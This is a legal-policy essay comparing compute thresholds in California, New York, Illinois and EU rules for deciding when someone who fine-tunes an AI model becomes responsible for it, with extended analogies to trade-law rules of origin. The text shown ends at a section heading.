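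The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) at first treated every modified copy of a model as a derivative, however much training the modifier had added. A company that published its weights might therefore have had to answer for a far more capable model that others built from them. Under the 5 June version of the bill, a copy stopped being a derivative once someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25% of the compute used to train the original.

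In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed this exception, although he disliked other changes made at the same time. He argued that an original developer who did most of the work should bear the consequences. He thought that if any fine-tuning ended the developer's responsibility, open models would in effect have no rules, because users can easily undo their safeguards. He also pointed to a new duty to give modifiers enough information to tell whether they had passed the 25% threshold. In practice, this meant disclosing the original model's training compute, which EU law does not clearly require.

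The fraction lasted about two weeks. For a hearing on 18 June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) proposed replacing it with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. That is close to 30% of the original's compute for a model just above 10^26 operations, and 3% for one that took 10^27. The fixed threshold was lower than the fractional one for every original above 1.2 × 10^26, so modifiers of the largest models would have become responsible after using much less compute. A year later, the European Commission did the opposite and replaced a fixed threshold for modifiers with a fraction.

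The committee acknowledged that, below the threshold, its proposal would require the original developer to guarantee the model's safety against other people's fine-tuning, which it doubted was possible. Leaked specifications, which the committee warned might be unreliable, put the training data for OpenAI's GPT-4 at 13 trillion tokens, so the 30 percent threshold would be 3.9 trillion. OpenAI's documentation indicated that behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens. The threshold was almost 20 million times that amount, and the original developer would have been responsible for any fine-tuning between the two. The committee's remedy was to let a state agency adjust the thresholds from 2027 as evidence accumulated.

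It also closed a loophole. Derivatives were exempt from most of the bill, and the definition did not require someone other than the original developer to own or operate them. A developer could have copied its own model to different hardware and claimed the exemption for the copy.

### What the original developer would have owed

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* used fine-tuning compute and cost to determine who was responsible for a modified model. A modifier who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. Copies with less fine-tuning, unmodified copies, and copies combined with other software were meant to remain derivatives of the original.

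The original developer did not have to shut down copies it did not control, or report incidents involving them. But it had to take reasonable care that derivatives would not pose unreasonable risks, and its testing had to account for later modifications, expressly including the removal of safeguards. It could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that a derivative would cause critical harm. So if a stranger removed an open model's refusals in a day, the legal question would have been whether the original developer should have released the model. The California Chamber of Commerce objected, in a letter the committee quoted, that liability should rest with the user who intended harm, since a developer cannot foresee or block every use.

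The final wording also appears to contain a drafting mistake, because the $10 million condition is in the definitions of both a fine-tuned derivative and a new covered model. Under the literal wording, a copy counted as a fine-tuned derivative only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. At the chip speed in the European Commission's example and an assumed price of $2 an hour, $10 million buys about 9 × 10^24 operations, so only fine-tunes between that figure and 3 × 10^25 would have qualified. A $10,000 fine-tune would not have, although such cheap modifications were the main reason for the category. The June proposal had no cost condition in this definition, so legislators probably added it to both definitions without noticing that it reversed the effect of one.

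Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so no court had to sort this out.

### Whose compute counts under SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, mainly requires developers to publish information and report incidents. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes compute from the original training run and from fine-tuning or other significant changes that the developer later makes to "a preceding foundation model". A developer therefore can't avoid the threshold by stopping the original run at 9 × 10^25 operations and doing the rest of the training as fine-tuning.

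Both Carnegie Endowment (2025) and Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describe this threshold as cumulative, which is plainly right for the model. The duties, however, fall on a "frontier developer", a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model "with respect to which the person has used ..." enough computing power to meet the 10^26 specification.

Suppose a small firm downloads an open model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it for a few dozen chip-hours. On one reading, the firm is not a frontier developer, because a frontier developer must have used 10^26 operations itself and the firm used almost none. On the other, the original model's compute counts as the firm's, because fine-tuning is a kind of training, the modified model is a frontier model, and the specification the firm has to meet includes the original training run. The phrase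 "a preceding foundation model" contains no requirement that the preceding model be the developer's own.

The own-compute reading is probably correct. The inherited reading counts computation that somebody else paid for and carried out toward the firm's total, which is hard to reconcile with the words "the person has used". Two other parts of the law support the own-compute reading. The legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and acknowledged that they might need separate legislation later. It also told the state's Department of Technology to keep the definition of frontier developer aimed at those "who are themselves at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which does not describe a firm that spent an afternoon fine-tuning someone else's model.

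But under this reading, a frontier model can have no frontier developer, which leaves nobody with the duties. If one company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company adds another 6 × 10^25, the result is a frontier model with 1.2 × 10^26, but neither company used 10^26 itself. The inherited reading would make the second company responsible. The EU guidelines have a similar gap just above 10^25.

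### Substantially modified models and the revenue test

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, but it does not define that phrase. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they decide when a change to a model is substantial, so each in effect writes its own test. Smaller frontier developers have to make the same decision but don't have to publish their criteria.

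The law also doesn't specify who must have made the modification. *More on SB 53*, a post on the Out of Control blog, argues that the original developer could be fined for changes by unaffiliated third parties, and proposes a sentence ruling this out. The enacted law doesn't include one. The worry seems exaggerated, because the duty arises when a developer *deploys* the modified version, and the original developer doesn't deploy a copy that someone else has altered and released. But a large developer that publishes weights may still have to consider in advance what fine-tuning could do to them, because deploying a model includes making it available for modification, and catastrophic risk includes foreseeable risk from deployment.

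For the light fine-tuner, revenue matters only if the inherited reading is right. A *large* frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Below that figure, the firm would owe what the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called a "less stringent transparency report". It has seven items:

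- the developer's website
- a way to contact it
- the release date
- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses
- any restrictions on use

The firm might not have to do even that, since it could argue that a light fine-tune is neither a new model nor a substantial modification. It would have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the law's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large developers. Someone who removes a model's refusals and posts the result is likely to be a small developer. Even on the broad reading, that person would have to publish at most a short web page, and none of its seven items would require disclosing that the refusals were gone.

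The revenue that makes a developer "large" can come from any business, so on the inherited reading, a supermarket chain with enough revenue would count as a large frontier developer if it fine-tuned an open frontier model to answer customers' questions. It would need a full framework for managing catastrophic risk, covering its use of outside evaluators and its protection of unreleased weights, and could be fined for not following it. This odd result is another reason to prefer the own-compute reading.

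### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed it in December 2025 and, in March 2026, signed the amendments she had negotiated. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's definitions of frontier model and frontier developer almost word for word, so both readings are possible in New York too. The amendments also removed distilled models from the definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

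Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) advises that companies that only use, deploy, license, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. Its list does not mention companies that fine-tune those models, so it doesn't settle whether such companies are frontier developers.

In her signing memo for New York's RAISE Act, Governor Kathy Hochul wrote that a developer reporting an incident involving a model that an unaffiliated third party has modified may state the limits of what it knows (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). This assumes that original developers will sometimes report on other people's versions, a point California's law does not address.

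Illinois's SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed Act, omits the words "the person has used" and defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that the enacted law counts the original training run together with later modifications.

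If the signed Act keeps the shorter definition of a developer, someone who lightly fine-tunes a model has a weaker defence in Illinois than in California. They can still argue that they did not train the model *using* that much computing power, but the Illinois definition would not expressly refer to the person's own use. The consequences are also greater for large companies in Illinois, which will need an annual independent audit from 2028.

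Few firms have had to worry about this so far. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counted only a handful of models above 10^26 operations at the time of writing, but cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. As open models above the threshold become common, more firms will fine-tune them.

### Three cases

The table shows whether a modifier would become responsible for the modified model as its developer or provider. In the first case, the modifier uses 10^20 FLOP, or about 56 hours on one H100 chip. The third case assumes the modifier pays more than $10 million, which it almost certainly would.

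| | Light fine-tune of a 2 × 10^26 model | Further training equal to half of a 10^24 model | 4 × 10^25 of further training on a 2 × 10^26 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute added (FLOP) | 10^20 | 5 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^25 |
| Share of the original | 0.00005% | 50% | 20% |
| Cumulative total (FLOP) | 2 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^26 |
| Fixed amount: SB 1047, final text | No | No | **Yes** |
| Cumulative: SB 53, own-compute reading | No | No | No |
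| Cumulative: SB 53, inherited reading | **Yes** | No | **Yes** |
| Fraction: SB 1047 in early June 2024 (25%) | No | No, original not covered | No |
| Fraction: EU one-third rule | No | **Yes** | No |

The one-third rule and SB 1047's final text lead to opposite results in the second and third cases. The modifier of the small model used one-sixtieth of SB 1047's fixed amount, but becomes a provider in the EU because it used half as much compute as the original developer. The modifier of the large model has no provider duties in the EU, although its added training used 80 times as much compute as the small model's modification and four times the amount at which EU law presumes that a model built from scratch has systemic risk.

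SB 1047 would always have made the modifier of a covered model responsible at a lower amount of compute than the one-third rule would. The bill set the modifier's threshold at 3 × 10^25 operations and covered only original models trained with more than 10^26. A third of 10^26 is about 3.3 × 10^25, which is already above the bill's threshold.

Cursor's Composer 2 clearly exceeds the one-third threshold but is probably outside all the American laws. Kimi K2.5 accounts for about a quarter of its compute, so Composer 2 would reach 10^26 operations only if training Kimi had taken 2.5 × 10^25, or about 130 trillion tokens. Composer 2.5 would reach 10^26 only if Kimi had been trained on about 78 trillion tokens, still more than twice as many as were used to train any of the Commission's reference models.

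### What each design is good for

A fixed amount is the easiest test for a modifier to apply. The modifier can tell from its own compute budget whether it will exceed the threshold, although under SB 1047 it also had to know whether the original was a covered model. A fixed amount also reflects the absolute scale of the modification. Adding 4 × 10^25 FLOP would cost about $45 million at $2 per chip-hour, and a firm that can spend that much can afford to test the result. The amount of new training that could create a dangerous ability may also depend little on how much compute the original developer used.

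But a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as models grow. If original models reach 10^28 FLOP, SB 1047's threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP will be 0.3% of the original compute, and ordinary modifications could shift responsibility away from the developer that knows the model best. The bill's $10 million cost condition would have partly offset this, because the same money would have bought more compute as chips became cheaper. Like any test of added compute, a fixed threshold also misses short fine-tunes that remove refusals. SB 1047 left the original developer responsible in those cases, which is useful only if the developer can anticipate the damage.

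Cumulative totals keep a large model covered even if it is built in a series of small steps. Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, a second firm adds 30% to that compute, and a third adds 30% to the new total. The final model has just over 10^26 FLOP. Neither modifier adds more than one third or uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP, but on the inherited reading of SB 53 the third firm becomes a frontier developer. The own-compute reading has this advantage only when a single developer splits up its own training.

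The inherited reading covers too much. Once a model is above 10^26, every later fine-tune is above it too, including one that teaches the model a shop's returns policy. This is the only test in the table that covers a light fine-tune that removes refusals, but only because it covers all light fine-tunes of such models. A legislature could avoid some of this by combining the designs, for instance by counting cumulative compute but exempting modifiers who add less than a small fixed amount. That would exempt the shop and close the gap between companies, but it would also exempt someone who removes refusals with a light fine-tune.

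A threshold set as a fraction of the original model's compute suits modifiers who use much less compute than the original developer. Its defenders often say it protects people who adapt small models, which is true compared with a low fixed threshold. A firm that adds 10^23 FLOP to a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10% of the original compute and stays below one third, but it would have used 30 times the fixed threshold in the Commission's 2025 draft. The fractional threshold is much stricter for small models than SB 1047's high fixed threshold. In the American laws, the protection for people who adapt small models comes from the 10^26 floor, and any of the three designs could include a floor.

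The fraction is also the hardest to check, because it depends on one figure that the original developer may keep secret and another that only the modifier has. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology must favour definitions that are simple, that people can apply before training starts, and that outsiders can verify. A fixed amount is the simplest and the easiest to apply before training, although outsiders would still need the modifier's chip records to verify it. A cumulative total is difficult to apply only when the original model's compute is near 10^26 operations. The department must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, and could propose clarifying whether "the person has used" includes compute that somebody else used first.

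## Percentage-of-value tests in trade law and fractions of compute

The value-content test is the trade rule closest to a compute fraction. It gives a product regional origin if a large enough share of its value comes from the region. The one-third rule is in effect such a test, measured in FLOP instead of dollars. A modifier that adds a third of the original model's compute has contributed a quarter of the total, so the rule is equivalent to a 25% content threshold.

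However, exporters and modifiers have opposite incentives. An exporter usually wants its goods to pass a value-content test, because passing earns a lower tariff, so it has reason to count every dollar of local work. A modifier has reason to leave out every operation it can, because crossing the compute threshold brings regulatory obligations.

### Three formulas and one coffee machine

Trade agreements calculate value content in several ways. Three common formulas are:

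- build-down: (price − foreign materials) ÷ price
- build-up: regional materials ÷ price
- net cost: (net cost − foreign materials) ÷ net cost

Foreign materials are those that don't qualify as regional under the agreement's rules. Net cost is the producer's total cost, which excludes profit, minus items such as marketing, royalties and shipping.

Suppose a factory sells a coffee machine for $100, made up as follows.

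| Part of the price | Dollars |
|---|---|
| Foreign materials | 38 |
| Regional materials | 20 |
| Factory labour and other production costs | 14 |
| Marketing, royalties and shipping | 10 |
| Profit | 18 |

The build-down formula gives 62%, because it counts everything except foreign materials as regional, including profit. The build-up formula gives 20%, because it counts only regional materials. The net cost formula gives 47%, because $34 of the $72 net cost is not foreign materials.

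The *North American Free Trade Agreement* (NAFTA), which linked the United States, Canada and Mexico from 1994, commonly required 60% under its version of build-down and 50% under net cost. The coffee machine meets the first threshold but not the second. Later American agreements have often set the build-up threshold at 35%, which the machine also fails to meet.

The result can change even if nothing changes in the factory. If the maker raises the price by $10 and still sells the machine, its build-down content rises to 65%. If the foreign supplier's currency gains 10%, the foreign materials cost $41.80 and the content falls to 58%, below NAFTA's threshold. LaNasa, whose paper Weiler and colleagues excerpt, complains that a product's origin can change this way from one day to the next. He adds that related companies can underprice the materials they sell each other to make the foreign share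 look smaller. NAFTA addressed this by requiring the net-cost formula when a producer had sold more than 85% of such goods to related companies over the previous six months.

### Why negotiators stopped counting everything

The United States and Canada had learned from their 1965 agreement on cars that a generous numerator makes a percentage test easier to pass. The agreement gave a car duty-free entry if foreign materials made up no more than half of its value, which is a build-down test. John Simpson, a Treasury official, explained in written testimony for the Senate Finance Committee's *Enforcing Rules of Origin Requirements Under the United States-Canada Free Trade Agreement* (1991) that profit, advertising, administrative costs and even executive bonuses counted as Canadian content. Carmakers therefore needed fewer Canadian or American parts.

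The free trade agreement that took effect in January 1989 used a different formula for cars:

(regional materials + direct cost of processing) ÷ (all materials + direct cost of processing)

The result had to be at least 50%, and the car also had to fall under a different tariff heading from its foreign parts. Negotiators had replaced a limit on foreign content with a list of what counted as regional content. They had also taken price out of the denominator, so changes in profit or shipping costs would no longer affect the result.

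This moved the dispute to the meaning of "direct". The agreement included costs that a company incurred directly in production or could "reasonably" allocate to it. It counted supervision and excluded advertising, but the text did not mention the purchasing department. In the coffee-machine example, the new formula gives 47% if all $14 of production costs are direct, and 44% if an auditor rejects $4 of them.

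### The Honda audit

In spring 1990, the US Customs Service began auditing Honda Civics built in Alliston, Ontario. The audit, its first of a carmaker under the new agreement, took almost two years. On 2 March 1992, Customs announced that the cars did not have enough North American content. According to the Los Angeles Times' *90,000 Hondas Face U.S. Duty*, the decision covered about 90,000 cars shipped between January 1989 and March 1990. At a duty of 2.5%, Honda stood to pay about $16.5 million, or roughly $183 a car.

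At least three figures circulated for the content of these cars. Honda put it at about 69%. Customs did not publish its result, which Honda's spokesman gave as 46%. Seven months earlier, a senator had cited press reports of a leaked Customs memorandum that gave 38%. The argument was over which costs to count and how to treat the engine, not where the factories were or what they made.

Honda built the engines in Anna, Ohio, and first argued that whatever North American content an engine had should count toward the car. *Rules of Origin, the Canada-U.S. FTA, and the Honda Case* (1993) explains that Customs instead applied an "all or nothing" rule: an engine that met the 50% test counted as wholly North American, and one that failed counted as wholly foreign. A $1,000 engine with $490 of regional content would therefore add nothing to the car's regional total, while one with $500 would add the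 full $1,000.

Customs also read "direct cost" narrowly. Honda had claimed the cost of on-site help from its parent company's Japanese engineers and the royalties that the American subsidiary paid to the parent. The 1993 article concedes that an outsider might question those claims. But it describes a ruling under which Customs counted only the foreign parts of certain engine components, ignoring their North American parts and production costs. It reports finding no basis for this in the agreement or its purpose.

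In a statement to the Senate Finance Committee, Honda complained that the interim regulations, published a week before the agreement took effect, only repeated the agreement's wording. Customs did not issue the final regulations until January 1992, almost two years after the last of the audited cars had crossed the border. Simpson told the senators that he had delayed the final regulations because of a disagreement with Canada over how to interpret the rules for cars.

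Canada had meanwhile published detailed guidance and a standard questionnaire. It audited motorcycles, cars and lawnmowers that Honda had exported from the United States and found that all of them qualified. These were different goods, so the contrast doesn't prove that Customs was wrong, but it suggests that the predictability of a percentage test depends on the guidance for calculating the percentage.

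### Roll-up and tracing

Under the all-or-nothing rule, a part that qualifies counts as entirely regional in later calculations, even if some of its content is foreign. Trade lawyers call this *roll-up*. They call the reverse *roll-down*, where a part that fails counts as entirely foreign despite its regional content. Roll-up saves a lot of paperwork because a buyer needs to know only whether a part qualified.

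Roll-up can also compound across stages of production. If every stage requires 50% regional content, a part that is half foreign counts as wholly regional at the next stage, where it can offset an equal value of other foreign parts. The finished product can then qualify with only 25% regional content. Customs lawyers argued that the 1989 agreement ruled out this "multiplier effect", according to the US General Accounting Office's *Implementation of the U.S.-Canada Free Trade Agreement* (1992), although others read it as allowing unlimited roll-up.

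Under *tracing*, the opposite approach, the producer follows foreign materials through every stage of production and subtracts their value from that of the finished product, even if they entered it inside a part that qualified. According to Johnson's *How the US Lost the Fight Over Automotive Rules of Origin*, General Motors, Ford and Chrysler pressed for tracing in NAFTA because they thought Toyota and Honda were abusing roll-up. NAFTA adopted a form of tracing for cars and light trucks. It kept roll-up for other goods, partly because their supply chains were likely to involve more unrelated companies, and tracing is much harder when suppliers have no reason to show one another their accounts.

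The USMCA (CUSMA in Canada), which replaced NAFTA in 2020, dropped most of the tracing system. It raised the regional content requirement for passenger cars in stages to 75% of net cost, and set a separate requirement with the same final level for core parts such as engines and transmissions. The three governments then disagreed about whether a core part that met its own requirement counted as wholly regional in the calculation for the whole car.

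Suppose a car has a net cost of $20,000. Its core parts account for $10,000 and are exactly 75% regional. The other $10,000 is half regional. With roll-up, the core parts contribute their full $10,000 and the rest contributes $5,000, so the car reaches 75% and qualifies. Without roll-up, the core parts contribute only $7,500, and the car fails at 62.5%.

The United States argued against roll-up at this stage. Its position surprised the North American car industry and the other two governments, according to Fasken's *US Loses CUSMA USMCA Dispute on Automobile Origin Rules* (2023). An arbitration panel sided with Canada and Mexico in a report made public in January 2023. The US Trade Representative's office called the decision "disappointing" and said it would discuss a resolution with the other two governments. Thirty years after the Honda audit, governments were still litigating how to treat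 a part's content after the part has passed.

### What it costs to prove origin

Honda told the senators that more than 100 employees had spent over 11,000 hours on the American audit before it was finished. They had made 12 major submissions and hosted auditors for 31 working days. At an assumed $50 an hour, the 11,000 hours cost $550,000, a thirtieth of the duty at stake, so the effort was plainly worthwhile for Honda. For an exporter with a single $100,000 shipment, a 2.5% duty comes to $2,500, and 50 hours of staff time at the same rate would use up the saving.

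LaNasa concludes that makers of complex goods often find it cheaper to give up the preference and pay the ordinary tariff. According to the General Accounting Office, about 80% of the American exports to Canada that would otherwise have faced duty were getting the preferential rate by the end of 1990, up from more than half in 1989. The remaining fifth is an upper limit on the share for which exporters gave up the preference because of cost, since the figure doesn't separate goods whose exporters skipped the paperwork from goods that would not have qualified.

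Some firms told the office that they bought the same ingredient at home and abroad and stored it together, so they could not say which had gone into a given product. One large exporter feared that listing every ingredient would reveal its formula. A customs broker who had checked 100 certificates of origin found errors in more than 80. Customs reported that the value test had caused "the most difficult problems" in running the agreement, even though it applied to only some products.

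Goods that qualify for a lower tariff can also be charged the ordinary one if the importer can't prove that they qualify. In June 2020 a cyberattack disrupted Honda's North American computer systems, and for a month Honda Canada couldn't provide certificates for the cars it imported. It paid the ordinary 6.1% tariff, which came to $493,106, according to the Canada Gazette's *Honda Canada Inc. Remission Order* (2026). Honda later obtained verification that the cars had qualified.

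Origin rules also affect what firms buy. In *From Final Goods to Inputs*, Conconi, García-Santana and colleagues (2018) identified the materials that NAFTA's rules gave producers a reason to buy within the region, then compared the growth of Mexico's imports of those materials from NAFTA partners and from other countries between 1991 and 2003. The rules reduced the growth of imports from other countries by about 30 percentage points relative to imports from NAFTA partners. The analysis relies mainly on tariff-shift rules, so the result doesn't show the specific effect of percentage tests, but it is good evidence that producers rearrange their supply chains to satisfy an origin test.

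### The same choices in FLOP

Anyone who defines a compute fraction faces the same choices as the car negotiators, starting with what to count in the numerator. Suppose the original model took 100 units of compute and a modifier's chips perform 45: 25 to train the final weights, 12 to generate training examples, and 8 for evaluations and failed experiments. Counting only the training gives 25%, adding the generated examples gives 37%, and counting everything in the chip records gives 45%. The modifier is below one third on the first count and above it on the other two, just as the coffee machine passed one formula and failed another.

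The European Commission, like the 1989 agreement, has tried to settle this by listing what to include. Its two definitions of training compute correspond roughly to the 25% and 37% figures. The lists will need the kind of detail that Canada published and Customs did not. Honda wanted its parent's engineers to count as production, and a modifier in a similar position would want as much of its computing as possible to count as research.

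The denominator is easier. Simpson removed price because it varied with profits and shipping, whereas the compute used to train a published original model is fixed, and the modifier can't inflate it. But the modifier can choose the denominator by choosing which model to modify. If two models are equally good and one took twice as much compute to train, a firm that builds on that one can do twice as much further training before it becomes a provider. Mexican factories changed suppliers in response to NAFTA's rules, and firms planning large modifications could well respond similarly by favouring originals that took more compute to train. The test would then unintentionally reward inefficient pre-training.

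The calculation also depends on whose records the regulator accepts. An importer who claims a preferential tariff must be able to produce a certificate, and US Customs can inspect the records behind it. A modifier below the one-third threshold files nothing. An original developer that keeps its compute secret may have the same worry as the exporter with the formula, but a certificate published with the weights that states only total compute would reveal much less than a list of ingredients.

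The result of a percentage test also depends on whether it applies to each item or to an average. The Government of Canada (2020) regulations under the USMCA allow averaging across categories of vehicles. Averaging compute across modifications would be a mistake because it could hide a large one. A firm that made one modification using 60% of the original model's compute and nine using 1% each would average 6.9%, although the regulator needs to look only at the large one.

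### Four modifiers in a chain

Roll-up and tracing matter most when several firms modify a model in turn. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 units of compute and publishes it. Firm A trains it further and publishes the result, then firms B, C and D each modify the previous firm's version. The firms are unrelated, and each stays below the one-third threshold.

In one version of the case, each firm adds 30 units, or 30% of the first model's compute. The final model contains 220 units, of which 120 are additions. In the other version, each firm adds 30% of the previous model's total, so the additions are 30, 39, 50.7 and 65.9 units, or about 186 in total. The final model contains about 286 units, and the original developer contributed 35% of them.

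The one-third rule compares one modification with one original model. The Commission gives no method for adding up a chain of modifications, but trade law has three.

Under roll-up, each modified version that stays below the line counts as wholly the original developer's work. A's 30 units count as part of the model that B receives, so B compares its addition with 130 units rather than 100. No modifier becomes a provider in either version, and more than half of the final model's compute comes from firms with no duties as model providers. A modifier exactly at the one-third line leaves the previous model with 75% of the total, the same figure as the USMCA's requirement for core parts. As with core parts, the original's share shrinks with each step, and after four such steps it is 0.75 to the fourth power, or 32%.

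Tracing compares each firm's contribution separately with the compute of the first model. If each firm adds 30 units, tracing doesn't change the outcome, because each is still at 30%. In the compounding version, B is at 39%, C at 51% and D at 66%, so all three become providers. Tracing prevents compute added by others from lowering a modifier's percentage, but it does not add small contributions together.

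In trade law, *cumulation* lets a producer count work done in several partner countries toward one threshold, as the 1989 agreement did with Canadian and American materials. Applied to the chain, it would add B's work to A's and compare the sum with the first model. The sum is 60% in one version and 69% in the other, so B becomes a provider in both. What happens next depends on whether the count restarts from B's model.

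| Rule | Providers if each firm adds 30% of the first model's compute | Providers if each firm adds 30% of its predecessor's total |
|---|---|---|
| Roll-up | Nobody | Nobody |
| Tracing, each firm counted alone | Nobody | B, C and D |
| Cumulation, restarting after each new provider | B and D | B and D |
| Cumulation, never restarting | B, C and D | B, C and D |

If compute is cumulated without a restart, every later modifier becomes a provider, including a shop that fine-tunes D's model on its returns policy. With a restart, the shop would become a provider only if the running total was already just below the threshold. An exemption for small additions would protect the shop. The 1989 agreement had no such exemption, but NAFTA let some goods qualify despite failing the tariff shift if the materials responsible made up no more than 7% of the good. With a similar exemption for compute, however,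 20 firms could each add 6% of the first model's compute, for a total of 120%, without any of them becoming a provider.

Restarted cumulation with a small exemption still seems the best of these rules for a chain, since it creates a new provider each time the model has changed substantially from the last provider's version. But it treats B harshly, because in the first version of the case B did no more than A and takes on the duties only because it came second. It also leaves a gap in the records. Under the EU's rules, B would document only its own 30 units, and nobody would document A's. Closing that gap would require a short record from every modifier, including those below the threshold, so the rule would use tracing for documentation and cumulation for duties.

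In practice, B may not know what A did. Exporters collect certificates from their suppliers because the certificates save them money, but B has a reason to avoid records of A's work, since they could make B a provider. A regulator could presume a high compute figure for any earlier modification without a record, so that B would prefer to build on documented models.

For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, each 30% addition in such a chain would take 4.5 trillion tokens and about 106,000 chip-hours, or some $210,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Hobbyists won't make four such additions by accident, but a company that wanted to divide a large modification among several firms could easily afford them.

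### Price, effort and effect

One objection to the comparison is that value reflects what buyers will pay, while compute is a physical count. If buyers pay $100 for a machine containing $38 of foreign parts, they have in a sense judged what the factory added, and a count of FLOPs includes no such judgement.

The Honda audit weakens this objection, because much of what Customs measured had no market price. One Honda company built the engine and another put it in the car, so the engine's value came from cost accounts. The parties' figures for the finished car ranged from 38% to 69%. Compute avoids some of these problems. An operation is the same in every country, exchange rates don't affect it, and related companies can't reprice it, although they can dispute who performed it.

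A market price would also be a poor guide to who made a modified AI model. Anyone can download an open-weight model for nothing. If a firm spent $50 fine-tuning one and sold the result, the firm would have added all the value under a build-down test, because its main material was free.

Compute measures the effort put into a modification rather than its effect on the model. This is the more serious objection to a compute test, but it applies to most value-content tests as well. The 1989 car formula and NAFTA's net-cost formula both measure production costs, so a factory that doubled its labour bill without improving the car would have raised its regional content. LaNasa makes the related point that value tests penalise efficient producers, because cheap labour adds less value. A compute test instead favours efficient modifiers, who can change a model more while staying below the threshold.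 As training methods improve, a fixed fraction of compute will allow larger and larger changes.

Negotiators accepted effort as a measure because prices had proved too easy to inflate, but a car also had to fall under a new tariff heading as well as reach 50%. Requiring both made sense because they feared giving a benefit to goods that didn't deserve it. For AI models, the greater fear is that a dangerous change will escape regulation. A regulator should therefore make either condition sufficient, so that a modifier becomes a provider by using a lot of compute *or* by changing the model significantly. The Commission's general standard leaves room for this, but the Commission would then need a way to judge the change itself, which it can't do by counting operations.

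## Substantial transformation and significant change

A regulator could judge the change itself by asking whether the result is a new thing. American customs officials have done this for more than a century under the substantial transformation standard, which is met when an article emerges with a new name, character or use. EU law has comparable open-ended standards for AI models, AI systems and products in general.

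### Corks, brushes, shoes and flashlights

The wording comes from a 1908 Supreme Court case about corks. The brewer Anheuser-Busch imported corks from Spain, paid duty on them and used them to bottle beer for export. American law refunded 99% of the duty on imported materials that a company used to manufacture exported goods, so the brewer claimed $27,000. Its workers had sorted and branded the corks, blown out the dust and insects, washed and steamed them, dipped them in glycerin and alcohol, and dried them, which took one to three days. Untreated corks would have spoiled the taste of the beer and let the gas escape. The Court rejected the claim. Justice McKenna wrote that a treated cork "is still a cork", and that manufacture requires a new and different article with a "distinctive name, character, or use".

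In Gibson-Thomsen (1940), an appeal court applied the same idea to country-of-origin labels. An importer bought wooden blocks marked "Japan", drilled holes that destroyed the marking, and added bristles to make toothbrushes and hairbrushes. The court held that the brushes needed no Japanese label because the blocks had become part of a new article. In *Substantial Transformation*, the customs lawyer Peterson points out that this work was not sophisticated. The brewer arguably did more to its corks and still lost, because the courts judged the result rather than the amount of work.

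McKenna joined the three criteria with "or", while the Gibson-Thomsen court joined them with "and". Later courts have accepted a change in any one of them, although Peterson knows of no recent decision that relied on a new name alone. Tuttle (2020) explains in *Substantially Transformed or Not, That Is the Question* that judges treat the name as the weakest evidence and concentrate on character and use, a sensible approach because products are easy to rename.

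*Uniroyal, Inc. v. United States* (Maletz, 1982) introduced the idea of a product's "essence". Uniroyal made uppers in Indonesia that were complete shoes except for the outsole, and its American customer Stride-Rite attached the soles. Customs refused to let the uppers into the country without an origin marking, and the court agreed. It held that the upper was the essence of the finished shoe and that attaching a sole was a minor operation compared with making the upper. The upper's intended use had not changed either, because Stride-Rite had only completed a process that Uniroyal planned from the start. The Federal Circuit upheld the decision in *Uniroyal, Inc. v. United States* (1983).

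Energizer Battery (2016) took the point about planned use further. The Court of International Trade found that assembling a flashlight from about 50 parts was not a substantial transformation, because each part had a predetermined use in the flashlight and assembly did not change the parts' form.

Six years later, in Cyber Power, a case about surge protectors and backup power supplies whose maker had moved production from China to the Philippines, the same court doubted that a predetermined use rules out transformation. If it did, the court reasoned, assembly could never transform anything, because manufacturers always make parts for some purpose. A finished flashlight is plainly different from a pile of 50 parts. The Energizer decision had allowed that "sufficiently complex" assembly could still count as transformation, but the court called the meaning of that phrase "a bit of a mystery"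 and sent the case to trial.

### An aircraft that stayed Brazilian

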